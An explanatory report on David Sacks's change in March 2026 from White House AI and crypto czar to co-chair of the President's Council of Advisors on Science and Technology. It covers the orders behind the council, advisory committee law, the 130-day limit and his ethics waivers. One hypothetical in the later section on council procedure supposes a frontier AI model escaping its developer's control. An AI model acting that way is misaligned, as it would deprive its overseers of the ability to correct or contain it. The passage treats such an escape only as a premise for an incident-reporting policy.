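# David Sacks as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

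## What was announced in March 2026

On 25 March 2026, the White House named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside experts that advises the US president, and confirmed David Sacks and Michael Kratsios as its co-chairs (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). At the time, news outlets were still calling Sacks the White House AI and crypto czar, the informal name for the official who steered President Donald Trump's policy on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency.

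The next day Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time in that job was over. He had been a temporary official limited to 130 days, and PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair* quotes him as saying, "We've now used up that time." He added that as co-chair he could "make recommendations on not just AI but an expanded range of technology topics". News coverage over those two days variously described the change as a bigger role for Sacks and as the loss of his job.

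Much of the interview was about legislation. The previous Friday, the White House had published a national AI framework, a proposal to replace differing state rules on AI with a single federal standard. Sacks said he would keep helping to advance it in his new role, Nandita Bose of Reuters reported. He also thought Congress could pass a bill with votes from both parties within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026).

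He was less forthcoming about the timing. TechCrunch's *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026) raised the possibility that his remarks on the war with Iran had played a part. Earlier in March, on the podcast he co-hosts, Sacks had urged the administration to find a way out of the war, and Trump had then told reporters that Sacks had not spoken to him about it. When Bloomberg asked about the episode, Sacks replied that he was not on the foreign policy or national security team and had given a personal view. Nothing in the reporting ties his departure to the podcast, and Lai and Lowenkron (2024) had already described the day limit in Bloomberg when Trump first picked him. But the limit counts days worked, which Sacks had spread over more than a year, so it does more to explain why the job had to end than why it ended that week.

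### The people and the offices

Sacks is a software entrepreneur and venture capitalist. He was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal in its early years, then founded Yammer, a workplace software company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion. In 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, an investment firm in San Francisco where he is still a partner. He and his friends discuss business and politics on the podcast *All-In*.

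Kratsios has spent more of his career in government than Sacks has. He was chief of staff at the investor Peter Thiel's firm before joining Trump's first administration, where he became chief technology officer and later acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering (Axios, 2024). He then became a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. In the second Trump administration, he is both assistant to the president for science and technology and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across federal agencies. Only the OSTP post requires Senate confirmation, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter.

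"Czar" is Washington slang for an official whom a president puts in charge of one subject across the whole government. The word has no legal meaning. Sacks's formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and he did not need Senate confirmation. A czar usually has no department to run, and his power comes from the president's willingness to listen to him and to let other officials know it.

PCAST's members are volunteers from outside the federal government. They study questions, write reports and send the president recommendations, which he is free to ignore, but they cannot make rules. Presidents have kept a panel of science advisers in some form since Franklin Roosevelt, and Thomas and Ambrose (2019), of the American Institute of Physics, traced the practice of establishing PCAST to George H. W. Bush.

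The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs the charters, membership, meetings and records of outside advisory panels such as PCAST. A special government employee is a temporary federal official whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365, under lighter ethics rules than regular staff. Sacks's time as a special government employee had drawn complaints well before March 2026. In a letter published in September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers told him that staying past the limit would raise new ethics concerns, and they suspected that he might already be doing so (Office of Sen. Warren, 2025).

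### A co-chair since January 2025

On 5 December 2024, a month after Trump won the election, *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* (Trump, 2024) announced that Sacks would be AI and crypto czar and would "also lead" the council. Most of the statement concerned AI and crypto, and the line about the council came at the end of the paragraph on Sacks's duties.

That closing line was the bigger news for people who follow science policy. In *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*, McKenzie (2024) contrasted the quick choice with Trump's first term, when the council lay dormant for nearly three years. She also noted that the head of OSTP normally chairs or co-chairs the council, and that Trump had not yet chosen one. He picked Kratsios about two weeks later. By the time Trump created the council in January, Sacks was to co-chair it with Kratsios.

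Trump established the council on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, by signing Executive Order 14177. The order (Federal Register, 2025) assigns the co-chair roles to the assistant to the president for science and technology and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, without naming either person. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), listed the special advisor as a co-chair under the nickname "A.I. and Crypto Czar". The next morning, Harvey (2025) reported in E&E News, in *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council*, that Sacks and Kratsios would co-chair the council and that Lynne Parker, a veteran of the first Trump White House, would be its executive director.

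After that, the council almost disappeared from public view. On 19 February 2026, 25 House Democrats wrote to "Director Kratsios and Chairman Sacks", mainly to protest proposed cuts to federal research budgets, but also to ask about the council (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). They had found no recent public record of its membership or progress. The newest material on OSTP's website dated from 2021, and the administration's summary of its first year in science and technology did not mention the council. They asked for a list of members, a meeting schedule and an account of anything the council had achieved.

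The letter's salutation is good evidence that members of Congress already regarded Sacks as the council's chairman five weeks before the March announcement, while he was still czar. The members who wrote it were political opponents trying to win a budget fight, and the lack of a public record does not prove that no work took place in private.

The White House named the 13 members 34 days later, on 25 March. The timing alone cannot show whether the letter sped up the decision. The appointments brought the council to 15 people, including its two co-chairs, out of a maximum of 24. Most of the new members were technology executives, such as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The council itself had already existed on paper for 14 months, with Sacks as a co-chair throughout.

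Several news reports gave a wrong or unclear date for the order establishing PCAST. Fox Business reported in *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* that Trump had established it "through an executive order on Wednesday", meaning 25 March, the day of the announcement. Deseret News (2026) put the order about two months before the announcement. In *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune of a "new" council that Trump had established "in January". Goldman didn't give the year, so readers in March 2026 would naturally have assumed January 2026.

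All of them were describing the order of 23 January 2025. As of August 2026, the Federal Register's list of later orders affecting it had only one entry from after the signing, a September 2025 order that continued the council, and none from March 2026. Some later accounts of the appointments gave the correct date, including the American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026).

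The mix-up was probably an honest mistake. A month without a year is easy to misread, and in October 2019 Trump did re-establish the council and appoint its first seven members on the same day. The mistake matters because if Trump had created the council that Wednesday, Sacks's role as co-chair would have been a new appointment on top of his existing job, and "promotion" would have been a fair word for it.

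### Conflicting reports about the czar title

Fox Business presented the new role as a promotion. It reported in its headline that Trump was "expanding" Sacks's role in AI and crypto, relying on an unnamed senior adviser to the president for the claim. "David will always be his crypto and AI czar," the adviser said, adding that the new role would let him advise on a broader range of critical technologies. Sacks also spoke to the network for the article. In the published quotes, he talked about keeping up the pace on "everything tech" and did not mention the 130 days.

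On 26 March, the conservative news site The Daily Signal reported the opposite. In *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that an administration official, also anonymous, had confirmed that Sacks would no longer serve as czar. The two reports look evenly matched because each relies on one unnamed person inside the administration, and both outlets had good access to it.

Sacks's own statement resolves the conflict between these reports. By the time Mitchell wrote, Sacks had said on television that he had used up his allotted days and that co-chairing the council was how he would "be involved moving forward". Bose and TechCrunch both took this to mean that he was stepping down. Fox Business appears to have published before the interview. In hindsight, the adviser's remark that Sacks would "always" be the president's czar sounds like a tribute to a friendship, but Fox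 Business presented it as a statement about who would hold a government post.

Fox Business was right that Sacks could now offer advice on more subjects, but wrong to assume that he would keep his old post while doing so. The council's remit is wider than AI and crypto, as Sacks told Bloomberg.

The reporters who called Sacks the czar on the day of the announcement, including Goldman, made no such claim about the future. They may have been right when they wrote, since the reports from that week do not give the date of his 130th day.

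Later coverage supports The Daily Signal's account. On 30 March Paul Hastings, a law firm that tracks crypto regulation for its clients, recorded that Sacks's term as czar had concluded. Fox Business corrected its account without saying so. On 8 June it interviewed him again and, in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026), called him the "former" czar in the first sentence. Ten days later Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said he had left earlier in the year to join the council and was stepping back from day-to-day involvement.

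It was less clear whether anyone would succeed him. *The White House No Longer Has a Crypto Czar* (2026), published in March by the trade publication FinTech Weekly, reported that the post was vacant and that the White House did not plan to fill it. The article gave no source for the second claim, which may have been accurate that spring, but the plan later changed.

On Saturday 19 September 2026, Trump wrote on his social media platform, Truth Social, that he would appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI force", but he gave no details of either. By Monday, officials and executives inside and outside the administration were competing for the job, according to Curi (2026) in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*. Gold (2026), in a Semafor column, *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, interpreted the promise as an attempt to smooth over the industry's recent bad publicity.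 According to a CNBC report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026), the appointee would be Trump's second AI czar, and the first had stepped down in the spring and moved into "an external advisory position".

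## What the post changed in Sacks's formal powers

CNBC fairly described Sacks's new role as co-chair as "an external advisory position". Executive Order 14177, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), defines the role. A co-chair cannot make policy or give agencies orders about it, and most of his powers only let him request things.

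### The co-chair's powers under the order

Section 2 gives the co-chair seats to the holders of two White House posts, the president's science adviser (Kratsios) and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Because Kratsios also runs OSTP, he may give another seat to the government's chief technology officer. The president appoints all other members from outside the federal government, and the co-chairs may choose up to two of them as vice chairs.

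Sacks's most useful power comes from section 3 of the order, which requires the council to respond to requests for "information, analysis, evaluation, or advice" from the president or the co-chairs. Sacks and Kratsios can therefore assign it work without waiting for Trump, though the order leaves open whether one co-chair can make a request alone. The council must also meet regularly and seek ideas from universities, companies, national laboratories, state governments and others. It answers questions from the National Science and Technology Council, a body of federal officials that coordinates research policy across agencies, and serves as the advisory panel that two older laws require, one on high-performance computing and one on nanotechnology.

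Under Section 4 of the order, agency heads must supply scientific and technological information when the co-chairs request it and the council needs it for its work, but only "to the extent permitted by law". The order sets no penalty for an agency that stalls. The council may create subcommittees and temporary working groups in consultation with the co-chairs. If a question involves classified material, the co-chairs may request security clearances for members who lack them, but the usual vetting process decides who gets one. Members receive travel expenses but no pay, and the Department of Energy covers the council's costs.

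Section 7 does not change any department's legal authority or the budget office's role in legislative proposals. A co-chair who disagreed with the Commerce Department about chip exports, for instance, could argue his case in a council report but could not overrule the department.

The order gave the council two years, until 23 January 2027. On 29 September 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14354, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, which extended the council and 21 other committees to 30 September 2027. It did not change the rules on who sits on the council or who leads it.

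### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act adds

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly out of concern that outside panels gave private interests a hidden way to influence government. Under the Act, a panel cannot meet until the government has filed a charter for it, and the charter must be renewed every two years. Another Department of Energy panel, for example, "may not meet if the Charter is not renewed biennially", according to its charter. Executive Order 14354 extended PCAST, but its charter still needs to be renewed.

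The government must announce meetings, normally at least 15 days ahead. Meetings are open unless there is a legal reason to close them, and the public may submit comments. The panel must keep minutes and make its records available, subject to Freedom of Information Act exemptions. Joe Biden's council left public records of this kind. The Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) announced a livestreamed online meeting only nine days beforehand. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), the minutes of a meeting that May, lists 28 members who took part.

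The co-chairs cannot convene the council on their own, because a federal employee, the designated federal officer, has to call or approve each meeting. Under the Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), which governed the council in Trump's first term, the officer also prepared the agendas, attended every meeting of the council and its subcommittees, and could adjourn a meeting in the public interest. That charter rested on an earlier executive order and provided for a single chair, so it is only a guide to present practice. There seems to be no public copy of a charter for the current council.

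The Act does not cover panels made up entirely of federal employees. It also does not cover a person who gives the president his individual opinion, so a phone call from Sacks to Trump creates no public record under the Act. Working groups can gather facts and write drafts in private if they report to the full council and not directly to the president. The secretary of energy can close all or part of a council meeting, for example to protect classified information or trade secrets.

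Executive Order 14177 leaves open whether the Act applies to the council. It assigns the president's duties under the Act to the secretary of energy "insofar as" the Act "may apply" to the council. Presidents often use this wording, which reflects an old constitutional doubt about how far Congress can regulate the way a president takes advice. The 2025 extension lists PCAST among the federal advisory committees and assigns the president's functions under the Act to the same secretary without that qualification.

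### The two posts compared

Trump set out the powers of the czar, or Special Advisor, in several orders rather than a single document. In his AI order of 23 January 2025, which appears in the notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, he directed the Special Advisor, the science adviser and the national security adviser to review the AI policies that agencies had adopted under Biden. He also gave them 180 days to produce an action plan, which the White House published that July. In December 2025, he directed the Special Advisor and the science adviser to draft a proposal for federal legislation that would preempt, or override, state law. A separate order made the Special Advisor chair of a working group on digital assets.

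When an agency heard from Sacks in 2025, he therefore often had a written assignment from the president. The co-chair's post differs from his role then in most of the ways that affect an official's formal power.

| | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | Co-chair of PCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | AI and crypto | Science, technology, education and innovation policy, including AI |
| Drafting and coordinating policy | Reviewed agency policies; helped write plans and legislative proposals | Requests studies; joins in recommendations |
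| Staff | Worked with White House policy staff | Small council staff, shared with Kratsios |
| Access to the president | Direct, as a White House adviser | Through the council's meetings and reports |
| Public-record duties | No duty to hold open meetings; White House records can stay closed for years | Charter, public notice, open meetings and available records, with exceptions |

Sacks had much more staff support as AI and crypto czar than the council usually provides. In December 2024, Trump chose the investor Sriram Krishnan as a senior policy adviser for AI at OSTP and said that Krishnan would work closely with Sacks. The council's own staff has usually been tiny, and its 2019 charter estimated its needs at two staff-years and $1 million a year.

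The two co-chairs are equals on the council, but Kratsios also holds other offices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017), a science adviser who is also an assistant to the president can give the president confidential advice and manages the National Science and Technology Council. Kratsios can therefore take a PCAST recommendation directly to the officials who would carry it out. Under the 2019 charter, the council reported to the president at meetings with him and through the director of OSTP. If the current charter keeps that arrangement, the council's written advice passes through Kratsios's office.

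Sacks has no comparable office of his own. *David Sacks is done as AI czar* judged that the move would leave him much further from the centre of power, which is true of his formal position. His friendship with Trump does not depend on a title, and Sacks may still influence him informally by telephone.

The law requires more of Sacks as co-chair than as czar only on public records. The Presidential Records Act generally shields the papers of the president's immediate staff from public requests until five years after the president leaves office. Some of Sacks's papers as czar may be easier to obtain, since Mitchell placed the czar post inside OSTP, which is subject to the Freedom of Information Act. But as czar, Sacks did not have to announce his meetings or let anyone watch them.

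### Whether the role widened

The co-chair roles date from the order of early 2025, as *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reported. Fox Business's claim that the March announcement "expanded" Sacks's role depends on several assumptions, including the mistaken one that the post was new to him.

The post also covers more subjects than the czar's job did. As co-chair, Sacks can ask for advice on fusion energy, quantum computing or science teaching, none of which a special adviser on AI and crypto had obvious reason to handle. But he had been able to do that since January 2025, so his combined responsibilities gained no new subjects in March 2026. He did gain a council with members. The White House had named no outside members before 25 March, and the right to request advice is worth little when there is nobody to give it. This is the best argument that the announcement increased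 his formal powers, and few of the news reports made it.

Sacks did not keep his old job as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the next major AI order gives that position no task. Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It sets up a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to the most capable ones. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency share the main work, and they must consult the science adviser, among others.

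Even a wider remit would not have made up for that loss. In 2025 Sacks had a formal part in writing the government's AI plan and its proposal to Congress. As co-chair he can recommend a plan on almost any technical subject, but other people decide whether to write it. In his post about the new members, which Taylor quoted, Sacks himself described the council's job as making "policy recommendations".

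### The 130-day rule

The limit Sacks cited comes from section 202(a) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It covers both paid and unpaid work in any period of 365 consecutive days. The section is part of the criminal law on bribery and conflicts of interest, and is meant to determine which ethics rules apply to whom.

The 130-day limit therefore applies only to status as a special government employee. An official who expects to work longer can stay in government as a regular employee, under stricter rules on outside income and investments. When Sacks said that he had used up his time, he meant his time under the lighter rules. He could in principle have remained czar by accepting the stricter rules, which would have been costly for a partner in an investment firm.

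The word "any" makes the period a rolling one, so earlier working days stop counting toward the limit as the window moves forward. If Sacks worked ten days in April 2025, those ten days became available again over the course of April 2026. When he spoke to Bloomberg on 26 March 2026, the latest 365-day window reached back to 27 March 2025, so his first two months in office no longer counted. Spread over a year, 130 days is two and a half days a week.

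The appointing office applies the test in advance by estimating in good faith how many days the person will work over the next 365. That estimate settles the person's status. Someone who unexpectedly works more days than estimated keeps the status for the rest of that period, but the office should not keep repeating an estimate that has proved wrong. Federal ethics guidance generally counts part of a day's work as a full day.

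Without a public log of Sacks's working days, there is no way to tell how he counted them. If his first year began with Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, his second was only 65 days old when he announced that he had used up his 130 days, so he could not have worked them all in that year. That would mean he was either counting over a rolling window or treating 130 days as the total for the whole appointment. TechCrunch's description of a "non-consecutive 130-day stint" suggests the total, while the statute's wording better fits a rolling window.

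If Sacks is still a special government employee, his days as co-chair very probably count toward the limit too. The definition of that status covers unpaid work and depends on the duties a person performs for the government. If each new title started a fresh count, an official could escape the limit by changing jobs every few months. The 2019 charter required the council's outside members to be special government employees, and the 2025 order suggests they still are, since it allows them the travel expenses due to people "serving intermittently in the government service".

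On that reading, Sacks had few or no days to spare when he stopped being czar, but the rolling window would soon have freed enough for part-time council work, though not for a full-time job. The calculation changes if the White House has given him some other status. The government appoints some advisory committee members as representatives of an industry or another outside group, and the 130-day definition does not apply to them because they are not government employees. Sacks's status is not public.

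### The puzzle over the co-chair's seat

Executive Order 14177 gives the second co-chair's seat to whoever is Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. This caused no difficulty until March 2026. The February letter from Foushee (2026) and other House Democrats gave Sacks both titles, as the order requires. After 26 March, he no longer did the special advisor's work but was still co-chair.

The White House did not explain in its 25 March statement on what basis Sacks sat on the council. It named Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs separately from the list of 13 appointees, and did not mention any other office that Sacks held. The separate listing fits better with Sacks sitting on the council by virtue of his office, which he may still have held that day, than with Trump appointing him afresh as a private citizen.

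Biden's rules would have avoided the problem because they let two members from outside the government serve as co-chairs alongside the science adviser, as FedScoop's *Trump re-establishes PCAST, says it will pursue science without 'ideological agendas'* pointed out. The chemist Frances Arnold and the geophysicist Maria Zuber held those positions in 2024. Trump's order revoked Biden's and has no equivalent provision. Read literally, it allows a private citizen to rise no higher than vice chair.

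An amending order would settle the question, and the council's charter or a record of Sacks's appointment might too. None of the three appears to be public, and the Federal Register had listed no amendment by August 2026. In late October, the White House's web page for the council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), still listed Executive Order 14177 as the council's foundation.

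Sacks may have kept the title of Special Advisor and merely stopped doing the job. The 130-day rule counts days of work, so holding the title without working would use up none of them. This would reconcile the anonymous accounts in Fox Business and The Daily Signal, but it fits poorly with later reports that call him the former czar.

It also became more awkward in October 2026, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) used the old nickname for Clayton's new role. If Clayton had also received the formal title of Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, he would replace Sacks as co-chair of PCAST under the text of the order. But there is no sign that he did, and leading a task force alone does not confer the title.

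A likelier explanation is that Trump wanted Sacks to co-chair the council and considered the announcement sufficient. A president can change his own executive order at any time, and Justice Department lawyers have taken the view that a president who departs from one has in effect modified or waived it, without needing to issue a new order first. On this view, Sacks holds the position because the president chose him, whatever the order provides. A one-sentence amendment would have removed the discrepancy, but it is quite possible that nobody in the White House noticed it.

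The answer matters very little in practice. Section 7 prevents anyone from using the order as the basis for a lawsuit against the government, and the council's advice is not binding. The most plausible problem is that an agency unwilling to hand over information would question Sacks's right to request it. Kratsios could then sign the request himself, since he still holds the office that goes with his seat.

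### From a request to a presidential decision

A later assignment from the task force to the council is a good test of how these rules work together. On 15 October 2026 the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter and agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) listed the three areas the report will cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Suppose that, in the last area, the council recommends that companies tell the government within three days when one of their frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of the time) escapes its developer's control.

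Executive Order 14177 obliges the council to answer requests from the president, its co-chairs and the National Science and Technology Council, but not from a task force. The co-chairs can first settle this formality by making the task force's request their own. They might then form a working group and ask agencies what they know about such escapes. Some of the evidence is likely to be secret because the June order classified the government's tests of AI cyber capabilities. Members without clearances would have to wait to get them or rely on public information.

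The working group can write its draft in private. The full council must then consider it at a meeting that the designated federal officer has approved and the government has announced. The public can watch unless the secretary of energy closes the session, and discussion of classified tests would be an obvious reason to close part of it. Sacks and Kratsios can steer the discussion, but the advice belongs to the council as a whole.

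The task force has 120 days to complete its work. If that period began when it adopted its charter, it ends on 12 February 2027. Under the original two-year limit, the council would have ceased to exist on 23 January, three weeks before that deadline, but the 2025 extension allows it to continue past then.

Once the report reaches Trump, he can ignore it, send it back with questions or accept the recommendation. If he accepts it, the work would move to other offices. An agency could negotiate a voluntary scheme with the companies. To make incident reporting a condition of selling AI to the government, White House staff would draft an executive order or an instruction to agencies, the budget office would circulate it for comment, and Justice Department lawyers would review it. Requiring every developer to report incidents would probably take an act of Congress. In 2025 Sacks could have worked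 on any of those drafts as an official assigned to them. As co-chair he has no formal part in them unless someone asks for the council's advice again.

Within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee, the president or his delegate must tell Congress what the president proposes to do about the recommendations, or why he proposes to do nothing. The Federal Advisory Committee Act therefore lets him reject a recommendation as long as Congress is told why. The 2019 charter gave OSTP the job of reporting to Congress. Executive Order 14177 excluded that job from the duties it delegated to the secretary of energy, but the 2025 extension delegates the president's functions under the Act without that exception, so it is unclear who would write the reply.

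## Sacks's investments and the ethics rules

*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that after the 2024 election, Sacks told Trump's team he would join the administration if he could keep working at Craft Ventures. His temporary status as a special government employee made that possible. Private employers may pay such employees for time spent on government work, as Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out in the letter about his working days, but they may not pay regular government staff for it. But the main criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to temporary officials too, and Sacks needed two waivers of it to work on crypto and AI.

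### What section 208 prohibits

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an official to take part in government business that would affect his own finances, but it does not restrict what he may own. A willful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

*Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), in the Code of Federal Regulations, explains when a conflict exists. An official has a conflict only if he takes part in a matter "personally and substantially", which can include giving advice, and knows he has a financial interest in it, meaning that he could gain or lose money from what the government does. The effect on that interest must also be direct and predictable. The amount of money makes no difference, but a gain that depends on speculative events, or on growth in the economy as a whole, does not count.

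The law treats the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and general partners as his own, along with those of any organization he serves as a director, partner or employee. Sacks therefore had to consider Craft's gains and losses as well as his own.

The government business must be a "particular matter", meaning it focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. A rule for meatpacking plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. A broad health reform bill is also too general, but writing the rules for its section limiting drug prices is a particular matter because that work focuses on drug companies.

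Some particular matters, such as contracts, lawsuits and license applications, involve specific parties. Others are "of general applicability" and affect a whole class, so an official can break the law by working on policy for an entire industry. In January 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026) asked the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche on this basis, alleging that he had issued a prosecution policy that helped the digital asset industry while he had a financial interest in it.

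### Exemptions and waivers

An official with a conflict can stay out of the matter or sell the asset. For matters of general applicability, the 2009 regulations also exempt small holdings, up to $25,000 in shares of any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them. The exemption is of little use to a venture capitalist because it covers only publicly traded shares, and start-ups are usually private.

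Sacks needs a waiver for larger or private holdings. Under section 208(b)(1), an agency can give one to any official if it decides that his interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of his work. The agency may also consider how sensitive the matter is and how much it needs the official, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers*.

Section 208(b)(3) provides a different waiver for special government employees on panels covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The official who appoints the member must certify that the need for his services outweighs the potential conflict of interest, so a member with a very large financial interest can still qualify.

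Many committee members need no waiver for their outside jobs. Section 2640.203(g) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets a special government employee on such a committee work on a matter of general applicability even if it affects their outside employer. For example, a chemist at a drug company may help write standards for vaccine trials while her employer develops a vaccine.

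The exemption applies only if the matter affects the member and his employer no differently from the rest of their class. It also covers only interests that come from employment, so it does not extend to shares in the employer. In another of the regulation's examples, an engineer at a defense contractor joins a panel on laser-guided missiles. His job alone would not disqualify him, but because he owns $20,000 of the contractor's stock, he needs a waiver or another exemption.

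### The two waivers of 2025

Sacks received the ordinary kind of waiver for crypto on 5 March 2025. White House counsel David Warrington wrote that it covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever, a news site. Sacks could therefore help write rules for crypto companies in general, but the waiver did not cover contracts with his own companies or investigations of them.

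By then Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, including at least $85 million that belonged to Sacks. They sold coins and shares in trading platforms, as Weiss reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (2025). Through Craft, Sacks kept hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies. He also kept interests in two funds that held digital assets or might buy them later.

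The White House accepted that Sacks's work could change the value of his private crypto stakes, but considered them too small to affect his integrity because they made up less than 3.8% of his investments. Warren quoted this reasoning in a May 2025 letter to the Office of Government Ethics (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

A small percentage of a rich man's investments can still be a large sum. If Sacks had $1 billion in investments, for instance, 3.8% would be $38 million. Warren asked for the total value and a copy of his financial disclosure form, which was not public at the time.

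She also asked whether the ethics office had supported the waiver. The White House had to consult the office, and the waiver said it had, but also that the decision was the White House's to make. The Lever reported that Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver.

The White House posted a second waiver, for AI, online in June 2025, although The New York Times dates both waivers to March. According to Axios (2025), the AI waiver indicated that Sacks was selling his stakes in companies that build the leading AI models or run the largest data centers, such as xAI and Meta, as well as his stake in Amazon. He kept hundreds of investments that the White House classed as software or hardware. The White House said that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but that many probably would in future. That prediction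 weakens the distinction between the AI and software companies, since venture investors often hold shares for years.

### The New York Times investigation

On 30 November 2025, The New York Times published its own analysis of Sacks's disclosures. Its reporters compared the labels in his filings with how the companies described themselves. They counted 708 technology investments that Sacks held directly or through Craft, including 449 in companies with ties to AI and 20 in crypto companies.

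The waiver listed only 11 of the 449 companies as AI interests. It listed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or services on their websites. Forty-one had AI in their names. The White House had said that Sacks had sold, or started to sell, "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might raise a concern. That percentage depends on which holdings the White House counted as a possible concern, and it would be very different if the 438 were included.

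The newspaper's count has weaknesses too. Most software companies mentioned AI in their marketing by late 2025, so a test based on marketing will link almost any of them to AI. It also counts companies rather than the value of Sacks's investments in them. The filings did not give the value of the stakes he kept or the dates he sold the others, and the newspaper acknowledged that this made it hard to tell whether he had profited from his government work.

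The clearest case of a policy that helped one of Sacks's holdings was the GENIUS Act, a law to regulate stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price. Sacks promoted the act while Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers. After the act passed in July 2025, BitGo advertised that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. Craft's stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation, though Sacks's personal share of that is not public.

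His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, replied that the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That would not be a defense under section 208, which also covers benefits to a whole class of companies. The waiver is a better defense, because it allowed him to work on industry-wide crypto policy. If the waiver was valid, the main question is whether the White House should have granted it.

Sacks also stayed on the board of Glue, an AI chat start-up he had helped found. In October 2025, Glue announced $20 million in new funding, some of it from Craft. As a director, Sacks had to treat Glue's interests as his own. Hoffman said that the rules allowed Sacks to stay on the board and that Glue had completed the funding the year before.

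The investigation also looked at access and favors, including a deal Sacks negotiated in May 2025 to send 500,000 AI chips, most of them from Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from the deal. Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited.

Sacks chose *All-In* to host a White House AI summit that July. The podcast asked sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to keep the podcast from being the only host. Hoffman said that the reception never took place and that *All-In* lost money on the summit.

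Sacks replied on X that the reporters had spent five months on accusations his side had "debunked in detail", and called the result a "nothing burger", as Ha reported in *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* (2025). He had already hired a defamation law firm to write to the newspaper, which he accused of mischaracterizing or ignoring the facts. The newspaper said it remained confident in its reporting, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

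On his podcast, Sacks said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and the job had cost him a lot of money. This may well be true, but nobody can check it without the values and dates missing from his filings. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. The crypto waiver, however, recorded only that the White House had consulted the office, and Sacks would not have needed the waiver if he had no conflict of interest.

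### The argument over expertise

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the documents were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. The comparison is a little unfair, because the statute allows waivers and an official who acts within a valid one does not break the law. Her main complaint was that the White House had not done the objective analysis that a waiver requires. The crypto waiver gives that complaint some support, because it was based on a percentage of an undisclosed total.

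Warren and seven other members of Congress connected the waivers to the 130-day limit. The White House had justified the lighter rules for Sacks partly by saying that he would serve temporarily. The members argued that if he exceeded the limit, he would keep the benefits of a short appointment, including his pay from Craft, without accepting its restrictions.

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in government, objects to the breadth of Sacks's job. It argues that temporary officials usually give expert help on a narrow subject, while Sacks shaped policy at every agency concerned with technology. It also expects PCAST's advice to enrich the council's members. The group writes of "a slew of ethics violations", but it cites no finding by a court or an inspector general that Sacks broke section 208.

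Fortune (2025) reported that many people in the technology industry defended him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Their best argument is that people who understand a young industry have usually invested in it, and that a government that excluded them would get worse advice. Sacks made a similar argument in a December 2024 post that Warren later quoted. He wrote that he would spend half his time in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge".

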